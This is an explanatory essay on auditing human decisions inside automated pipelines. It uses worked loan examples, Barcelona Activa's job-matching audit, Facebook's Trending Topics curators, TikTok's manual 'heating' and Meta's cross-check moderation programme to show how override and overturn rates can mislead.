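# Auditing human judgment in decisions shared between people and AI

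## Where people decide inside automated systems, and what it means to audit them

Banks, employers, courts, welfare offices and online platforms divide many of their decisions between software and staff. A model is a program that turns data about a case into a score or a recommendation. At some point a person accepts the result, changes it or sends the case elsewhere. Organisations often call the whole process "automated", and auditors tend to treat it that way, testing the model for errors and for differences between groups but not testing the staff's decisions. An audit of human judgment applies the same kind of tests to those decisions.

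Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, distinguished fully automatic decisions, such as a spam filter's, from partly automatic ones, such as a bank employee's decision on a loan after an AI system has assessed the customer's credit. He thought many of the risks of discrimination are similar in both. So an auditor needs to examine the whole *decision pipeline* rather than the model alone. The pipeline is the sequence of automated and human steps that leads to one outcome for one person or post. A *discretionary step* is a point in the pipeline where a person may choose among outcomes and no rule fixes the choice.

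### One application, from start to finish

Before a woman applies to a bank for a loan, staff have already shaped her chances by choosing which facts the bank's model receives and which past cases it learns from. Those cases reflect earlier human judgments. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts how a British medical school in the 1980s built a program to sort applicants, using admission files from earlier years as examples. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the earlier selectors had done so. Human bias could therefore reach applicants without anyone changing the program's output.

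Once the model has scored her application, a clerk may remove some loans from a machine-generated list of loans to offer her. This is *curation*, in which a person selects, edits or removes items that a machine has proposed. An underwriter, the employee who judges credit risk, then reads the model's recommendation to approve or decline. A decision that differs from the recommendation is an *override*, and the *override rate* is the share of the model's recommendations that people override.

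If the underwriter is unsure, or lacks the authority to approve so large a sum, they may pass the file to a senior colleague. This is *escalation*, passing a case to someone with more authority or wider discretion. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy watchdog, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against relying on software to escalate unusual cases by itself, because a system can detect high uncertainty and still have no mechanism for handing the case to a person.

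If a bank turns down an applicant, she may appeal, and someone looks at the file again. The *overturn rate* is the share of reviewed decisions that a later review reverses. A low overturn rate is hard to interpret because it can result from sound first decisions or from reviewers who uphold every decision without scrutiny.

Real pipelines are messier, and much of what people do in them is not recorded. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the job-matching service of Barcelona Activa, the city council's economic development agency, using about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. When an employer sends in a vacancy, one analyst handles both the search and the selection. The analyst turns the employer's wishes into filters and keywords, runs a search on a commercial platform called TalentClue, reads the resulting profiles, and draws up a shortlist.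 The employer then interviews candidates and hires.

The agency does not record the keywords or the reasons for including or dropping a candidate. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody can now establish how often they did. The agency also cannot see how the platform ranks people or whom a search excluded.

### Why organisations allow discretion, and why it worries people

A bank could remove most of these steps and decide by the score alone. One reason to keep them is that the human decider may have *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the model lacks. For example, an underwriter who phones an employer may learn that a gap in earnings was parental leave. The other reason is that some cases are unusual. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that algorithms follow rules fixed in advance and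 cannot adapt to novel or marginal circumstances. The EDPS gives an example of the sort of case that needs a person, a benefits claim where official income records contradict the declared income.

The same freedom allows officials to act on prejudice and to reach different answers on the same file, which is unfair to somebody even if neither official is prejudiced. Green borrows the public administration scholar Michael Lipsky's idea that front-line officials face a paradox. They must treat everyone alike by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, but doing more of one means doing less of the other. Algorithms appeal to governments partly because they seem to offer consistency.

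Evidence is mixed on whether human discretion narrows or widens racial disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a study of college admissions, reviews earlier findings. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened child-welfare calls narrowed the gap between the rates at which Black and white children were screened in for investigation to 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone. In pretrial detention, judges' discretion widened racial disparities. An auditor therefore should not assume that the human step is either the safeguard or the problem.

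### Deferring to the machine, and deferring when it suits

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Reviewers may also defer to a machine for reasons other than misplaced trust. They may lack the time or skill to form their own view, fear the consequences of overriding a recommendation that turns out to have been correct, or prefer to leave the responsibility with the computer.

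Lawmakers have still relied heavily on human review. Green surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that, according to the great majority of the evidence, people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. If a reviewer approves whatever the system proposes, the decision is automated in practice, even if the reviewer is formally responsible for it.

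*Selective adherence* means following a machine's advice mainly when it agrees with one's own prior view. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) cites a 2023 article by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc on public-sector decisions that has the term in its title. For example, an underwriter who distrusts self-employed people might agree and move on when the model declines a self-employed applicant, but look for a reason to refuse when it approves one. Selective adherence can leave an ordinary number of overrides, all leaning the same way, whereas heavy automation bias leaves very few.

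### A worked example

To detect that lean, an auditor needs a measure that compares groups. The *impact ratio* is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by that of the most favoured group. For example, if 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants receive a benefit, the ratio is 67/90, or 74% (Raghavan and Kim, 2026, *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*).

The usual threshold is four-fifths, or 0.80. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based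 on very few people.

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for loans. The model recommends approving 600 in each group. Underwriters then review the files.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Model recommends approval | 600 | 600 |
| Model declines, underwriter approves | 80 | 20 |
| Model approves, underwriter declines | 30 | 110 |
| Final approvals | 650 | 510 |
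| Override rate | 11% | 13% |

An auditor who tests only the model compares 600 with 600, gets an impact ratio of 1.00 and finds no disparity. But 51% of B applicants receive final approval, against 65% of A applicants, a ratio of 0.78. That is below the benchmark, and with groups this large the gap is far too wide to attribute to chance.

Counting overrides does not fix the audit, because an override rate combines approvals of people the model declined with refusals of people it approved. Underwriters overrode the model a similar number of times in each group, 110 in A and 130 in B, but mostly to approve people in A and to decline people in B. They approved 20% of the people in A whom the model had declined (80 of 400), compared with 5% in B (20 of 400). They declined 5% of the people in A whom the model had approved (30 of 600), compared with 18% in B (110 of 600). The result could be worse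 even if the override rates were identical. If underwriters overrode the model 120 times in each group, always to approve in A and always to decline in B, final approvals would be 720 and 480, a ratio of 0.67.

Checking each kind of override separately against the benchmark would also have missed the problem. If the underwriters had made only their rescues, approvals would have been 680 and 620, a ratio of 0.91; with only their refusals, approvals would have been 570 and 490, a ratio of 0.86. Both ratios pass. The pipeline fails because the same group of applicants loses a little at each step, and only the final outcome reflects the combined loss.

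Barcelona has the opposite pattern, with little overall difference between women and men but larger gaps for some types of job. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that Galdón-Clavell found was not statistically significant. The hiring figure deserves some caution because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. For full-time jobs, however, analysts shortlisted 9.00% of women and 11.87% of men, a ratio of 0.758. For jobs paying between €15,000 and €24,000, the rates were 7.43% and 9.45%, a ratio of 0.786.

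The US guidelines would not usually require anyone to look for such things. Under their "bottom line" provision, agencies first examine the total selection process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they ordinarily do not expect the employer to examine its components. This is a sensible way to ration enforcement, but it stops too early to show where in the process people are treated differently.

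Galdón-Clavell uses 0.80 only as a benchmark, and notes that EU and Spanish law have no equivalent number. Its legal status is uncertain even in the United States. In June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. It acknowledged that they were still in effect. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Liability for unequal effects would survive the rescission because Congress wrote it into the statute, as the law firm Seyfarth Shaw observes in *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative* (2026). The calculation is useful to an auditor whatever its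 legal status.

### What an audit can ask

The 0.78 in the example shows that the human step produced a gap, but not that the underwriters were prejudiced or even mistaken. They may have had private information, for example that the 110 people they refused in group B had submitted forged payslips. To find out more, an auditor has to ask whether each decision was recorded, whether it was right, and whether the underwriters treated the groups even-handedly. These questions need different evidence, and a good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others.

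Recording comes first because the table above could not be made without a *decision log*, a record made at the time of what the model output, what the person did, and why. Barcelona Activa had no such record of its analysts' choices, so Galdón-Clavell could measure the shortlisting gaps but could not tell how much of them came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts. Data on qualifications and experience were also missing, so it is unclear how far the candidates differed to begin with. Under the US guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact from an employer's failure to keep data on it if the employer also employs fewer people from a group than the labour market would suggest.

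It is harder to tell whether a decision was right, because outcomes are often seen only for some decisions. This is the problem of *selective labels*. The bank, for instance, learns who repays only among the people it lends to. In the example, the problem is much worse for group B. Of the 110 overrides in group A, 80 led to a loan, so the bank can eventually check 73% of them against repayment. In group B, only 20 of the 130 did, or 15%. Repayment data cannot test the refusals that did group B the most damage. Researchers have methods for estimating error when outcomes are missing, but these require extra assumptions.

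Another approach is *blind re-review*, in which a second person judges a case without seeing the first decision or the model's output. Auditors can do this without waiting to see whether a loan is repaid, and it is good at exposing inconsistency. It is weaker evidence of correctness, since two reviewers who share a prejudice will agree.

Checking for even-handedness requires comparing overrides between groups, separately for each direction of override. Treatment can be uneven even when every individual decision was sound. Suppose the payslips of all 110 refused applicants in group B really were forged, so the underwriters were right to refuse them. If the underwriters phoned employers to check payslips from group B but rarely did so for group A, forgers in group A would have got their loans, and no review of the refusals in group B would find them.

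## Facebook's Trending Topics: news curators behind an algorithm

From 2014 to 2018, Facebook showed many users a short list of news topics beside their main feed, under the heading "Trending". Software proposed the topics, and a small team of contractors decided which ones appeared. Facebook called them reviewers, but most of the press called them curators. In 2016, under political pressure, the company tested the curators' decisions for bias and published the result. The test is a useful example of auditing human judgment and of how such an audit can fall short.

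Facebook had given people a large role because the software had missed important news. When protesters and police clashed in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, critics complained that Facebook seemed to favour videos of the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity stunt. The company then moved away from a purely algorithmic list, according to a Guardian report carried by MacSurfer.

### From proposed topic to published topic

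The software found topics in two ways, according to Osofsky (2016), writing for Facebook in *Information About Trending Topics*. It looked for subjects with many mentions and a sharp recent rise in mentions, and it scanned RSS feeds, the automatically updated lists of headlines that news sites publish. Some topics in the Trending section were therefore not trending on Facebook. A former curator quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook Admits Its Trending Section Includes Topics Not Actually Trending on Facebook* said the aim was to push more hard news into people's feeds.

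The curator's first job was to check that a proposed topic referred to a current event. People talk about #lunch every day, for example, but it is not news. The Awl's *If You Trend It, They Will Click* quotes guidelines that instructed curators to assume a pending topic was real until proven otherwise. After accepting a topic, the curator gave it a category and wrote a short description, using facts reported by at least three outlets from a list of more than a thousand. The curator also chose which article to attach, a choice that MacSurfer's *Leaked documents show how Facebook editors were told to run Trending Topics* describes as a matter of individual judgment.

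Curators could also make a topic more prominent. They checked the home pages of ten large news outlets and could mark a story as a "National Story" if at least five led with it, or a "Major Story" if seven did. The top level, "Nuclear", required all ten to lead with the story and an editor to approve the label, according to Motherboard.

If the software picked a poor name for an event, a curator could replace it. Osofsky's example is a hurricane in Mexico that the software might surface as "Baja" and "Cabo", which a curator could combine under "#Odile". Facebook called this "injecting", and used the same word for the more consequential step of adding a newsworthy topic that the main review tool had not proposed. TechRaptor's *Facebook Releases Trending Topics Guidelines After Accusations of Bias* (2016) explains that curators could add such a topic only if it appeared in a second tool, which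 showed what was popular on Facebook. If a story appeared in neither tool, curators were supposed to report the gap to engineers.

Curators could also exclude a topic, usually for 24 hours, which Facebook called "blacklisting". They had to give one of six reasons: the topic was not a real event, duplicated another topic, had only a loose link to the news, had already trended and had no new development, had too few sources, or came from hoax sources. Facebook advised curators to use the last two reasons rarely and to consult a copy editor first. A topic came back for another review if the software still proposed it after the exclusion ended.

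Curators rejected about 40% of the topics in the queue before a second algorithm tailored the list to each user. If each proposed topic counts as a recommendation to publish, that is the override rate, not counting any topics that curators added or renamed.

### The allegation and the company's description of its product

On 9 May 2016 Gizmodo, a technology news site, published an anonymous former curator's allegation that colleagues had routinely kept conservative news off the Trending Topics list. The curator had kept notes at the time of omitted topics, including the Drudge Report, a conservative news site, and Scott Walker, the Republican governor of Wisconsin. The curator thought some colleagues were biased and others did not recognise the stories. Other former curators denied consciously suppressing conservative news.

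The allegation was more damaging because Facebook had described the product as mostly automatic, whereas people know that editors choose a newspaper's front page. Facebook's website attributed the list to factors such as engagement, timeliness and location, and did not mention curators. After the Gizmodo story, its vice-president of search, Tom Stocky, wrote that the company did not insert stories "artificially". But three former editors, who all denied personal bias, told the Guardian that they had inserted stories to make the list more topical. John Thune, the Republican who chaired the US Senate's commerce committee, accepted that private companies may hold their own views, but complained that Facebook might be misleading users about how it made the list. After the company replied, he said that the system relied on human judgment "more than previously acknowledged" (Senate Commerce Committee,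 *Thune Statement on Facebook Response to Questions About “Trending Topics” Bias Allegations*).

Describing a curated product as automatic also discourages outsiders from asking about the curators' records. Thune nevertheless wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask whether the company kept a record of curators' decisions to add or remove stories and, if not, whether it could reconstruct those decisions (Senate Commerce Committee, *Thune Seeks Answers from Facebook on Political Manipulation Allegations*).

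### What Facebook's review compared

Facebook's lawyers spent two weeks investigating. They interviewed curators and supervisors, examined training and oversight, and analysed Facebook's data on curators' decisions. They found that curators had approved conservative and liberal topics at "virtually identical" rates, as the company's general counsel reported in *Response to Chairman John Thune's letter on Trending Topics* (Stretch, 2016).

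Press accounts of the letter give different figures for the data. eWeek's *Facebook to Thune* (2016) reports an analysis of 3,000 decisions, while The Hill mentions data logs for more than 600. These may be different parts of the review. According to eWeek, the one clear trend was that curators more often boosted moderate topics, meaning those popular across the political spectrum. A rule that favored stories leading several large outlets at once would probably have roughly this effect.

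Stretch also reported that the investigators could not substantiate any specific claim of suppression, and that most of the subjects named in the press had trended more than once. The second finding is weak evidence against suppression, because a subject can trend in March and June and still be wrongly excluded in April. The interviews are not much stronger, because Facebook treated a breach of the guidelines as grounds for dismissal, which gave current curators a reason not to admit to one.

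The company conceded that it could not rule out isolated misconduct or unintentional bias. It also disclosed that its guidance before July 2015 may have blocked or delayed topics that major news organisations were not covering. This seems to me the most important finding in the letter, because it explains how conservative stories could be left out without any curator intending it. Jay Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, offered a similar explanation in The Baron's *Newsfeed saga unmasks the human face of Facebook*. He thought curators with little authority stuck to major outlets to avoid embarrassing mistakes, and so missed stories circulating only on right-wing sites through "bureaucracy more than bias".

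### Can equal approval rates rule out bias?

Comparing approval rates takes little work and doesn't require judging whether any single decision was right. Here it provides some evidence that Facebook did not order its curators to suppress conservative news, since such an order would probably have produced a large gap. But equal rates are reassuring only if the two sets of proposed topics deserved approval equally often.

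Suppose the software proposes 100 conservative and 100 liberal topics, and curators approve only topics about real news events.

| | Conservative topics | Liberal topics |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 100 | 100 |
| About a real news event | 75 | 60 |
| Approved | 60 | 60 |
| Real news events rejected | 15 | 0 |

The approval rate is 60% for both conservative and liberal stories, yet curators have rejected a fifth of the genuine conservative stories and none of the genuine liberal ones. Even-handed curators would have approved 75 conservative stories and 60 liberal ones, but an auditor comparing approval rates would have suspected them of favouring conservatives.

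The queue could plausibly have become lopsided like this because the software drew partly on news sites' feeds. If those feeds gave less weight to stories from the right, a conservative story would have needed more attention on Facebook for the software to propose it. The conservative stories it did propose would then have been stronger on average and would have deserved a higher approval rate. It is unclear whether this happened, and the list of a thousand outlets did include Breitbart and the Drudge Report. An approval rate cannot show whether this happened, because it excludes topics that the software never proposed.

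An auditor could fill in the second row of the table by having reviewers of mixed politics do a second, blind review of a sample of proposed topics. The auditor would also need a sample of popular stories that the software missed.

A curator who excluded a topic on Monday could accept it on Tuesday, and an auditor who counted topics rather than decisions would record an approval, even though delaying news by a day can do most of the harm of excluding it. The auditor also has to examine which topics curators added, how they described them, which articles they attached and how prominent they made them. Stretch's summary covers prominence, but the only comparison it reports between liberal and conservative topics is of approvals.

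The allegation was also partly about individual curators, but the published comparison pooled all of them. The team at one time had as few as 12 people. If 11 of them approved 60% of conservative topics and the twelfth, who handled an equal share, approved only 40%, the overall rate would fall from 60% to 58.3%. Even if all 3,000 decisions had concerned political topics, split evenly between left and right, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 3.5 percentage points. With 600 decisions, it could produce a gap of about 8 points. The comparison could therefore have missed a curator who rejected a third of the conservative topics that colleagues would have accepted. Comparing curators who worked similar shifts would be a better test.

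Facebook was in a better position to audit its curators' judgment than Barcelona Activa, which kept no record of why its analysts dropped candidates. Facebook's curators were supposed to record a reason for each exclusion, so an auditor could check whether they used "not a real event" more loosely against one side. But a log of exclusions would miss topics that curators left waiting because they did not recognise them, which was part of what the former curator alleged. Logs from after July 2015 also could not show the effect of guidance that Facebook had already withdrawn.

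### After the curators left

Stretch announced refresher training, escalation procedures and more oversight of the team. Facebook also dropped its lists of approved outlets. On 26 August it ended the written descriptions, explaining in *Search FYI* that the change would let it cover more topics in more countries and leave its team with "fewer individual decisions". It dismissed the contractors who had done the editing.

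Within days, Trending promoted a false story that Fox News had fired its presenter Megyn Kelly for supporting Hillary Clinton. Facebook apologised and explained that the topic had attracted enough articles and posts to qualify, and that the people reviewing topics had accepted it because they believed it was real. The August announcement had said that people would still confirm that topics referred to real events.

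The reviewers now had fewer safeguards. Under the old rules, a curator who accepted the Kelly story would have had to write a description of it and find three listed outlets reporting the same facts. Facebook had introduced that requirement to get accurate summaries, but it also guarded against hoaxes. The company removed the list of outlets in May and the descriptions in August.

Caitlin Dewey of the Washington Post then monitored the list on four accounts during working hours from 31 August to 22 September. In *Facebook has repeatedly trended fake news since firing its human editors* (2016), Dewey counted five stories that were plainly false and three that were seriously inaccurate. No matching count exists from before the dismissals, so it is uncertain how much the list deteriorated. Still, curators searching for three reputable sources would very likely have rejected the Kelly story.

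Facebook had reduced the number of visible decisions, but people still decided how sharp a rise in mentions made a topic eligible and how many articles were enough. Those choices applied to every story at once, and outsiders could not see who had made them. In January 2017 the company changed the rules again, basing a topic's place partly on how many publishers were covering it. This brought back a rough form of corroboration, now performed by software. Facebook closed Trending in June 2018, saying that people found it less and less useful and that it accounted for less than 1.5% of clicks to news publishers.

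### Manual boosting at TikTok

Staff at other platforms have continued to promote content by hand. In January 2023, Emily Baker-White reported in the Forbes article *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* that employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance, could push chosen videos into users' main feeds until they reached a target number of views. Staff called this "heating" and used it to attract influencers and business partners. Some broke the rules by promoting their own accounts or those of people close to them. TikTok did not label the heated videos, so viewers could not tell them from videos the algorithm had recommended.

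According to an internal TikTok document, "heated" videos, which staff had chosen to promote, accounted for around 1–2% of daily views. TikTok said that promoted content made up about 0.002% of videos in US feeds, and that only a few people there could approve it. Both figures could be correct, because a few videos can get many views. An auditor should ask for the share of views, since that measures how much of what people watched staff chose.

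Outsiders know much less about TikTok's records than about Facebook's. TikTok evidently traced some improper promotions to employees, which suggests that it logged at least some of the activity. But it has not published a list of the videos its staff promoted with the reasons for each choice, so outsiders cannot test whether staff favoured particular groups or viewpoints. Even with access to the logs, they could not use the approval-rate method unless TikTok also recorded the videos that staff considered but did not promote.

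## Meta's cross-check: extra human review for selected users

Facebook removed the editors from Trending Topics in 2016 but kept using human judgment to catch mistakes in moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break its rules. Since 2013, the company, renamed Meta in 2021, has run a programme now called cross-check. When software or a moderator flags a post by certain users, Meta leaves the post up and has more people review it before taking any action.

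The programme became widely known in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former employee. Meta then referred it to the Oversight Board, which the company had set up to review its content decisions and whose policy recommendations it can reject. Much of what outsiders know comes from the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*, published in December 2022. The Board asked Meta 74 questions, and the company answered 58 in full.

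Meta told the Board that it was attempting about 100 million enforcement actions a day, such as deleting a post or covering it with a warning screen. Even at 99% accuracy, it would make a million mistakes a day.

### Five reviews for one post

Suppose a politician on one of Meta's lists posts a video, and software flags it as a threat of violence. Under the arrangements that the Oversight Board described, the video could go through five reviews:

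1. Software or a moderator decides that the post breaks a rule. An ordinary user would lose the post at this point.
2. A Regional Market Team looks at it. These are employees and contractors who know the language and the country. They can clear the post but cannot remove it.
3. The Early Response Team looks at it. This is the first team that can order removal, and it has much wider discretion. It can leave up a post that breaks the rules because the post is newsworthy, or because it breaks the letter of a rule but not the spirit.
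4. If the case is an extreme one, poses a significant risk to the company or the community, or divides the staff, the Early Response Team can review it again with policy specialists and the public policy, communications and legal teams.
5. The company's global leadership can make the final decision.

If anyone from the second review onwards finds the post "non-violating", the process ends and the post stays up. Users can like and share it throughout the process, though Meta said in its reply to the Board that it already removed some "extremely high severity" content while a review was pending.

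The Early Response Team, which can order a removal, does not need to know the post's language or region. It relies on translations and notes from the Market Team, which has no power to remove posts. If the Market Team misses a local insult, the Early Response Team will probably miss it too, so the second review adds less than it appears to.

The later stages also involve considerations beyond whether the post breaks a rule. Public policy staff deal with governments, some of which are on the lists. The Board wanted a review path free of business considerations for posts that matter for human rights. Meta replied that public policy was one of many teams it consulted and that no single team's interests decided the outcome.

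### Ordinary users, the ranked queue and automatic exemptions

Most users don't get this extra review. Meta removes their post, may add a "strike" that counts towards suspending the account, and in some cases allows an appeal. At the time of the Oversight Board's briefings with Meta in early 2022, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement went through cross-check to reviewers who could apply the full set of policies and exceptions. The Board thought Meta was misleading the public by continuing to say that the same policies applied to everyone.

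Meta opened a second route, General Secondary Review, to some users in 2021 and to all users in early 2022. An algorithm called the cross-check ranker scores each flagged post on how sensitive the topic is, how severe the penalty would be, how likely the flag is to be wrong, how many people the post will probably reach, and how sensitive the account is. High-scoring posts wait in a queue for review by a contractor or a Market Team, but the Market Teams must review listed users' posts first. If nobody reviews a post within two to four days, it "times out" and Meta carries out the original decision.

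The ranker gives the most weight to the topic and the account. An account's sensitivity depends partly on how high in the company a mistake would be escalated, so well-connected users have an advantage in the algorithmic queue as well as on the lists.

Some accounts also had "technical corrections", which automatically blocked enforcement of a particular rule. Meta's example is reputable publishers that software misclassifies as spammers because they post often. Meta checked for technical corrections before it considered cross-check. In early 2022 they blocked about a thousand enforcement actions a day, and four kinds were active on 21 September 2022.

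| Route | What happens to a flagged post at first | What happens if nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary enforcement | Meta removes it | It stays down |
| Listed user | It stays up | It stays up |
| General Secondary Review | It stays up for two to four days | Meta removes it |
| Technical correction | It stays up | It stays up |

The last column matters a great deal when there are too few reviewers. Listed users' posts then stay online longer, whether or not they break the rules, while posts in the ranked queue come down even if they are harmless.

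With a technical correction, nobody judges the post, so an auditor has to examine the earlier decision to exempt the account. Examining one such decision may not be enough. Meta admitted that separate teams had given the same account different exemptions, which together protected it from many kinds of enforcement. Each team may have had a sensible reason, but nobody had decided to exempt the account so widely.

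### The lists and the delays

Choosing who goes on a list is also a matter of judgment, and for years Meta hardly controlled it. Before September 2020, most employees could add a user, according to Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system*. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and other entities, such as pages. By then Meta allowed only a designated group to add entities, but it told the Board that a single employee could still do so without review.

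Meta had a dedicated team to make sure eligible government officials were on the lists, and the company could add businesses based on how much they spent. It had no comprehensive system for finding the journalists and human rights defenders who might need protection in a given country. The Oversight Board concluded that the programme was built more directly around business concerns than human rights.

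Coverage was also uneven by region. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, 20% of the listed entities and 42% of the content that went through the list-based route. Per user, they had about two and a half times as many listed entities as the rest of the world and about seven times as much reviewed content. The number of listed entities explains only part of the difference in reviewed content. On average, each listed entity in the two countries also had nearly three times as much content under review as one elsewhere, perhaps because it posted more or because Meta's systems flagged more of what it posted.

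The Board repeatedly asked to see the lists, and after almost five months Meta provided limited data without names. A quarter of the listed Instagram accounts had no country or language in the data, and Meta did not class them as either civic or business partners. Nobody outside the company could check whether a government's critics had the same protection as its ministers.

Reviews of listed users' posts were slow. According to Meta's figures for March 2021 to February 2022, a final decision took more than five days on average overall, about 12 days for posts from the United States and about 17 for those from Syria and Afghanistan. One decision took 222 days. The overall average looks low compared with the others. North American posts made up 42% of the content, so if they took 12 days each, they alone would contribute about five days to the average. Either the true mean was well above five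 days or the figures don't cover quite the same posts.

Meta explained that the longest waits were for content it considered less harmful. But it acknowledged that posts get most of their views soon after they go up, so removing a post after 12 days prevents very little of the harm. The Board cites press reports that the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent, and that people viewed the video 56 million times before Meta took it down. Meta blamed a backlog. It confirmed that it had removed only the content, although the usual penalty would have been to disable the account.

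### Why the overturn rate does not measure accuracy

Meta judged cross-check largely by its overturn rate, the share of flagged posts that the extra reviewers found to be within the rules. On the list-based route, the rate ranged from 30% to 90% over about a year. On the ranked route, it was about 80% in February 2022 and about 70% from March to May.

Meta called this figure "the efficacy rate of the cross-check system" and wanted it to be high, because if reviewers never reversed anything, Meta would be checking the wrong posts. This reasoning is partly right, since extra review is wasted on flags that are always right, but the rate counts reversals without showing which reviewer was right. Suppose two teams each review 100 flagged posts, of which 60 are within the rules and 40 are not.

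| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted posts left up | 60 | 35 |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 0 | 25 |
| Overturn rate | 60% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 100 | 50 |

Team A and Team B have the same overturn rate, even though Team A makes no mistakes and Team B does no better than chance. A third team that left up every post to avoid angering celebrities would have an overturn rate of 100%. To tell these teams apart, Meta would need an independent judgment of a sample of posts, for example from blind re-review.

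The overturn rate also depends on how accurate the flags are. If Meta improved its software to flag fewer innocent posts, the rate would fall even if the reviewers were as accurate as before. A swing from 30% to 90% could come from changes in the software, in what listed users were posting, or in how lenient the reviewers were.

The Oversight Board pointed out that Meta was not considering whether the final decisions were correct. Yet the Board used the same figures to argue that Meta was probably removing many harmless posts that had timed out of the ranked queue. That inference assumes that the second reviewers were mostly right, but it is still fairly safe. Even if a quarter of the reversals had been mistakes, more than half of the posts that people reviewed would have been harmless. The posts that timed out had lower scores, but the scores depended more on topic and account than on the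 chance of a mistake, so many of those posts were probably harmless too.

### A process that corrects one kind of mistake

Cross-check begins only after a person or Meta's software flags a post, so the extra reviewers never see a threat that both miss. They can prevent a wrongful removal, but they cannot correct a wrongful decision to leave a post up.

The rule that one favourable finding ends the process further favours keeping posts up. Suppose each reviewer misjudges one post in ten, and the mistakes are independent. A flagged post comes down only if every reviewer finds that it breaks the rules. A post that does break them therefore has a 19% chance of staying up with two extra reviews, the minimum before Meta can remove a listed user's post, and a 34% chance with four. A harmless post has a 1% chance of being removed with two reviews and a 0.01% chance with four.

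Real reviewers' mistakes are not independent, particularly when one team relies on another's translation, so the actual effect is probably smaller, though it would be in the same direction.

Meta knew about the tilt and preferred it, telling the Board that preventing wrongful removals was generally more important than limiting views of rule-breaking posts, because of "the perception of censorship". Meta had other ways to find posts it had missed, including early human review of posts it expected to go viral. But the same Market Teams did that review, so they had to split their time between it and cross-check.

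### The Board's recommendations and Meta's defence

The Oversight Board found that Meta had given it no evidence that the company tracked whether cross-check decisions were more or less accurate than ordinary ones. The Board had asked for that comparison in May 2021, when it ruled on Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump. Meta also had no statistically significant data on whether listed users received lighter penalties. So after nine years, Meta could not show that the programme achieved its main purpose.

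The Board made 32 recommendations. On metrics, it asked Meta to publish:

- the rates of wrongful removals and of wrongful decisions to leave posts up, along with how many views were at stake in each
- overturn rates for each review team and category of user
- both the mean and the median time to a decision, by country and language
- the number of views that posts received while awaiting review, if Meta eventually removed them.

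Counting views is a good idea because an error rate counts a post that 50 people saw the same as one that 56 million saw. The median wait is useful because a few waits of 200 days can pull the mean far above the typical wait.

The Board recommended that Meta review every entity on the lists at least once a year, with at least two people from separate reporting lines taking part, and remove users from the lists if they repeatedly broke the rules. It also wanted audits by outsiders. With internal audits alone, Meta would be checking its own choice of whom to protect.

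Meta's strongest argument for cross-check is that some kind of second review is needed. Clegg (2021), in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, gave the examples of activists raising awareness of violence and journalists reporting from conflict zones. A moderator with little context can easily mistake their posts for the violent or extremist content they document. Meta also argued that a mistake about a very large page affects everyone who follows it, and that lists can protect dissidents from opponents who organise mass reporting of their posts.

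The Board's cases support much of this. Meta had wrongly removed an Indigenous artist's work opposing hate, a news outlet's report on the Taliban and a post about breast cancer symptoms. In the artist's case, several human reviewers made the same mistake. Meta recognised these errors only after the Board raised them, which suggests that cross-check was not reliably reaching the people Meta cited to justify it. The cases support choosing posts for extra review by their content more than they support a list of users that includes large advertisers.

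Meta refused five of the recommendations. It would not publicly mark the accounts of listed politicians, media organisations and business partners, because hackers might target accounts whose posts were slow to come down. It also would not let users apply to join the lists, because it expected people to game the process. Both risks are real, but the Board had considered the first and thought extra account security could manage it. Meta also declined to publish how many views rule-breaking posts gained during delays. It gave no security reason for this and pointed instead to its existing reports on how common harmful content is across its platforms, which cannot show how much cross-check adds to it.

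### Changes since the opinion

In March 2023 Clegg announced that Meta would carry out 11 recommendations fully and 15 partly, consider one more and take no action on five. The Oversight Board has since reported that Meta cleared the backlog of posts from listed users and cut its list of enforcement exemptions by more than half. In April 2024 the company renamed the list-based route Sensitive Entity Secondary Review. Users can ask Meta to leave them off the lists, but it will not confirm whether they were ever on one.

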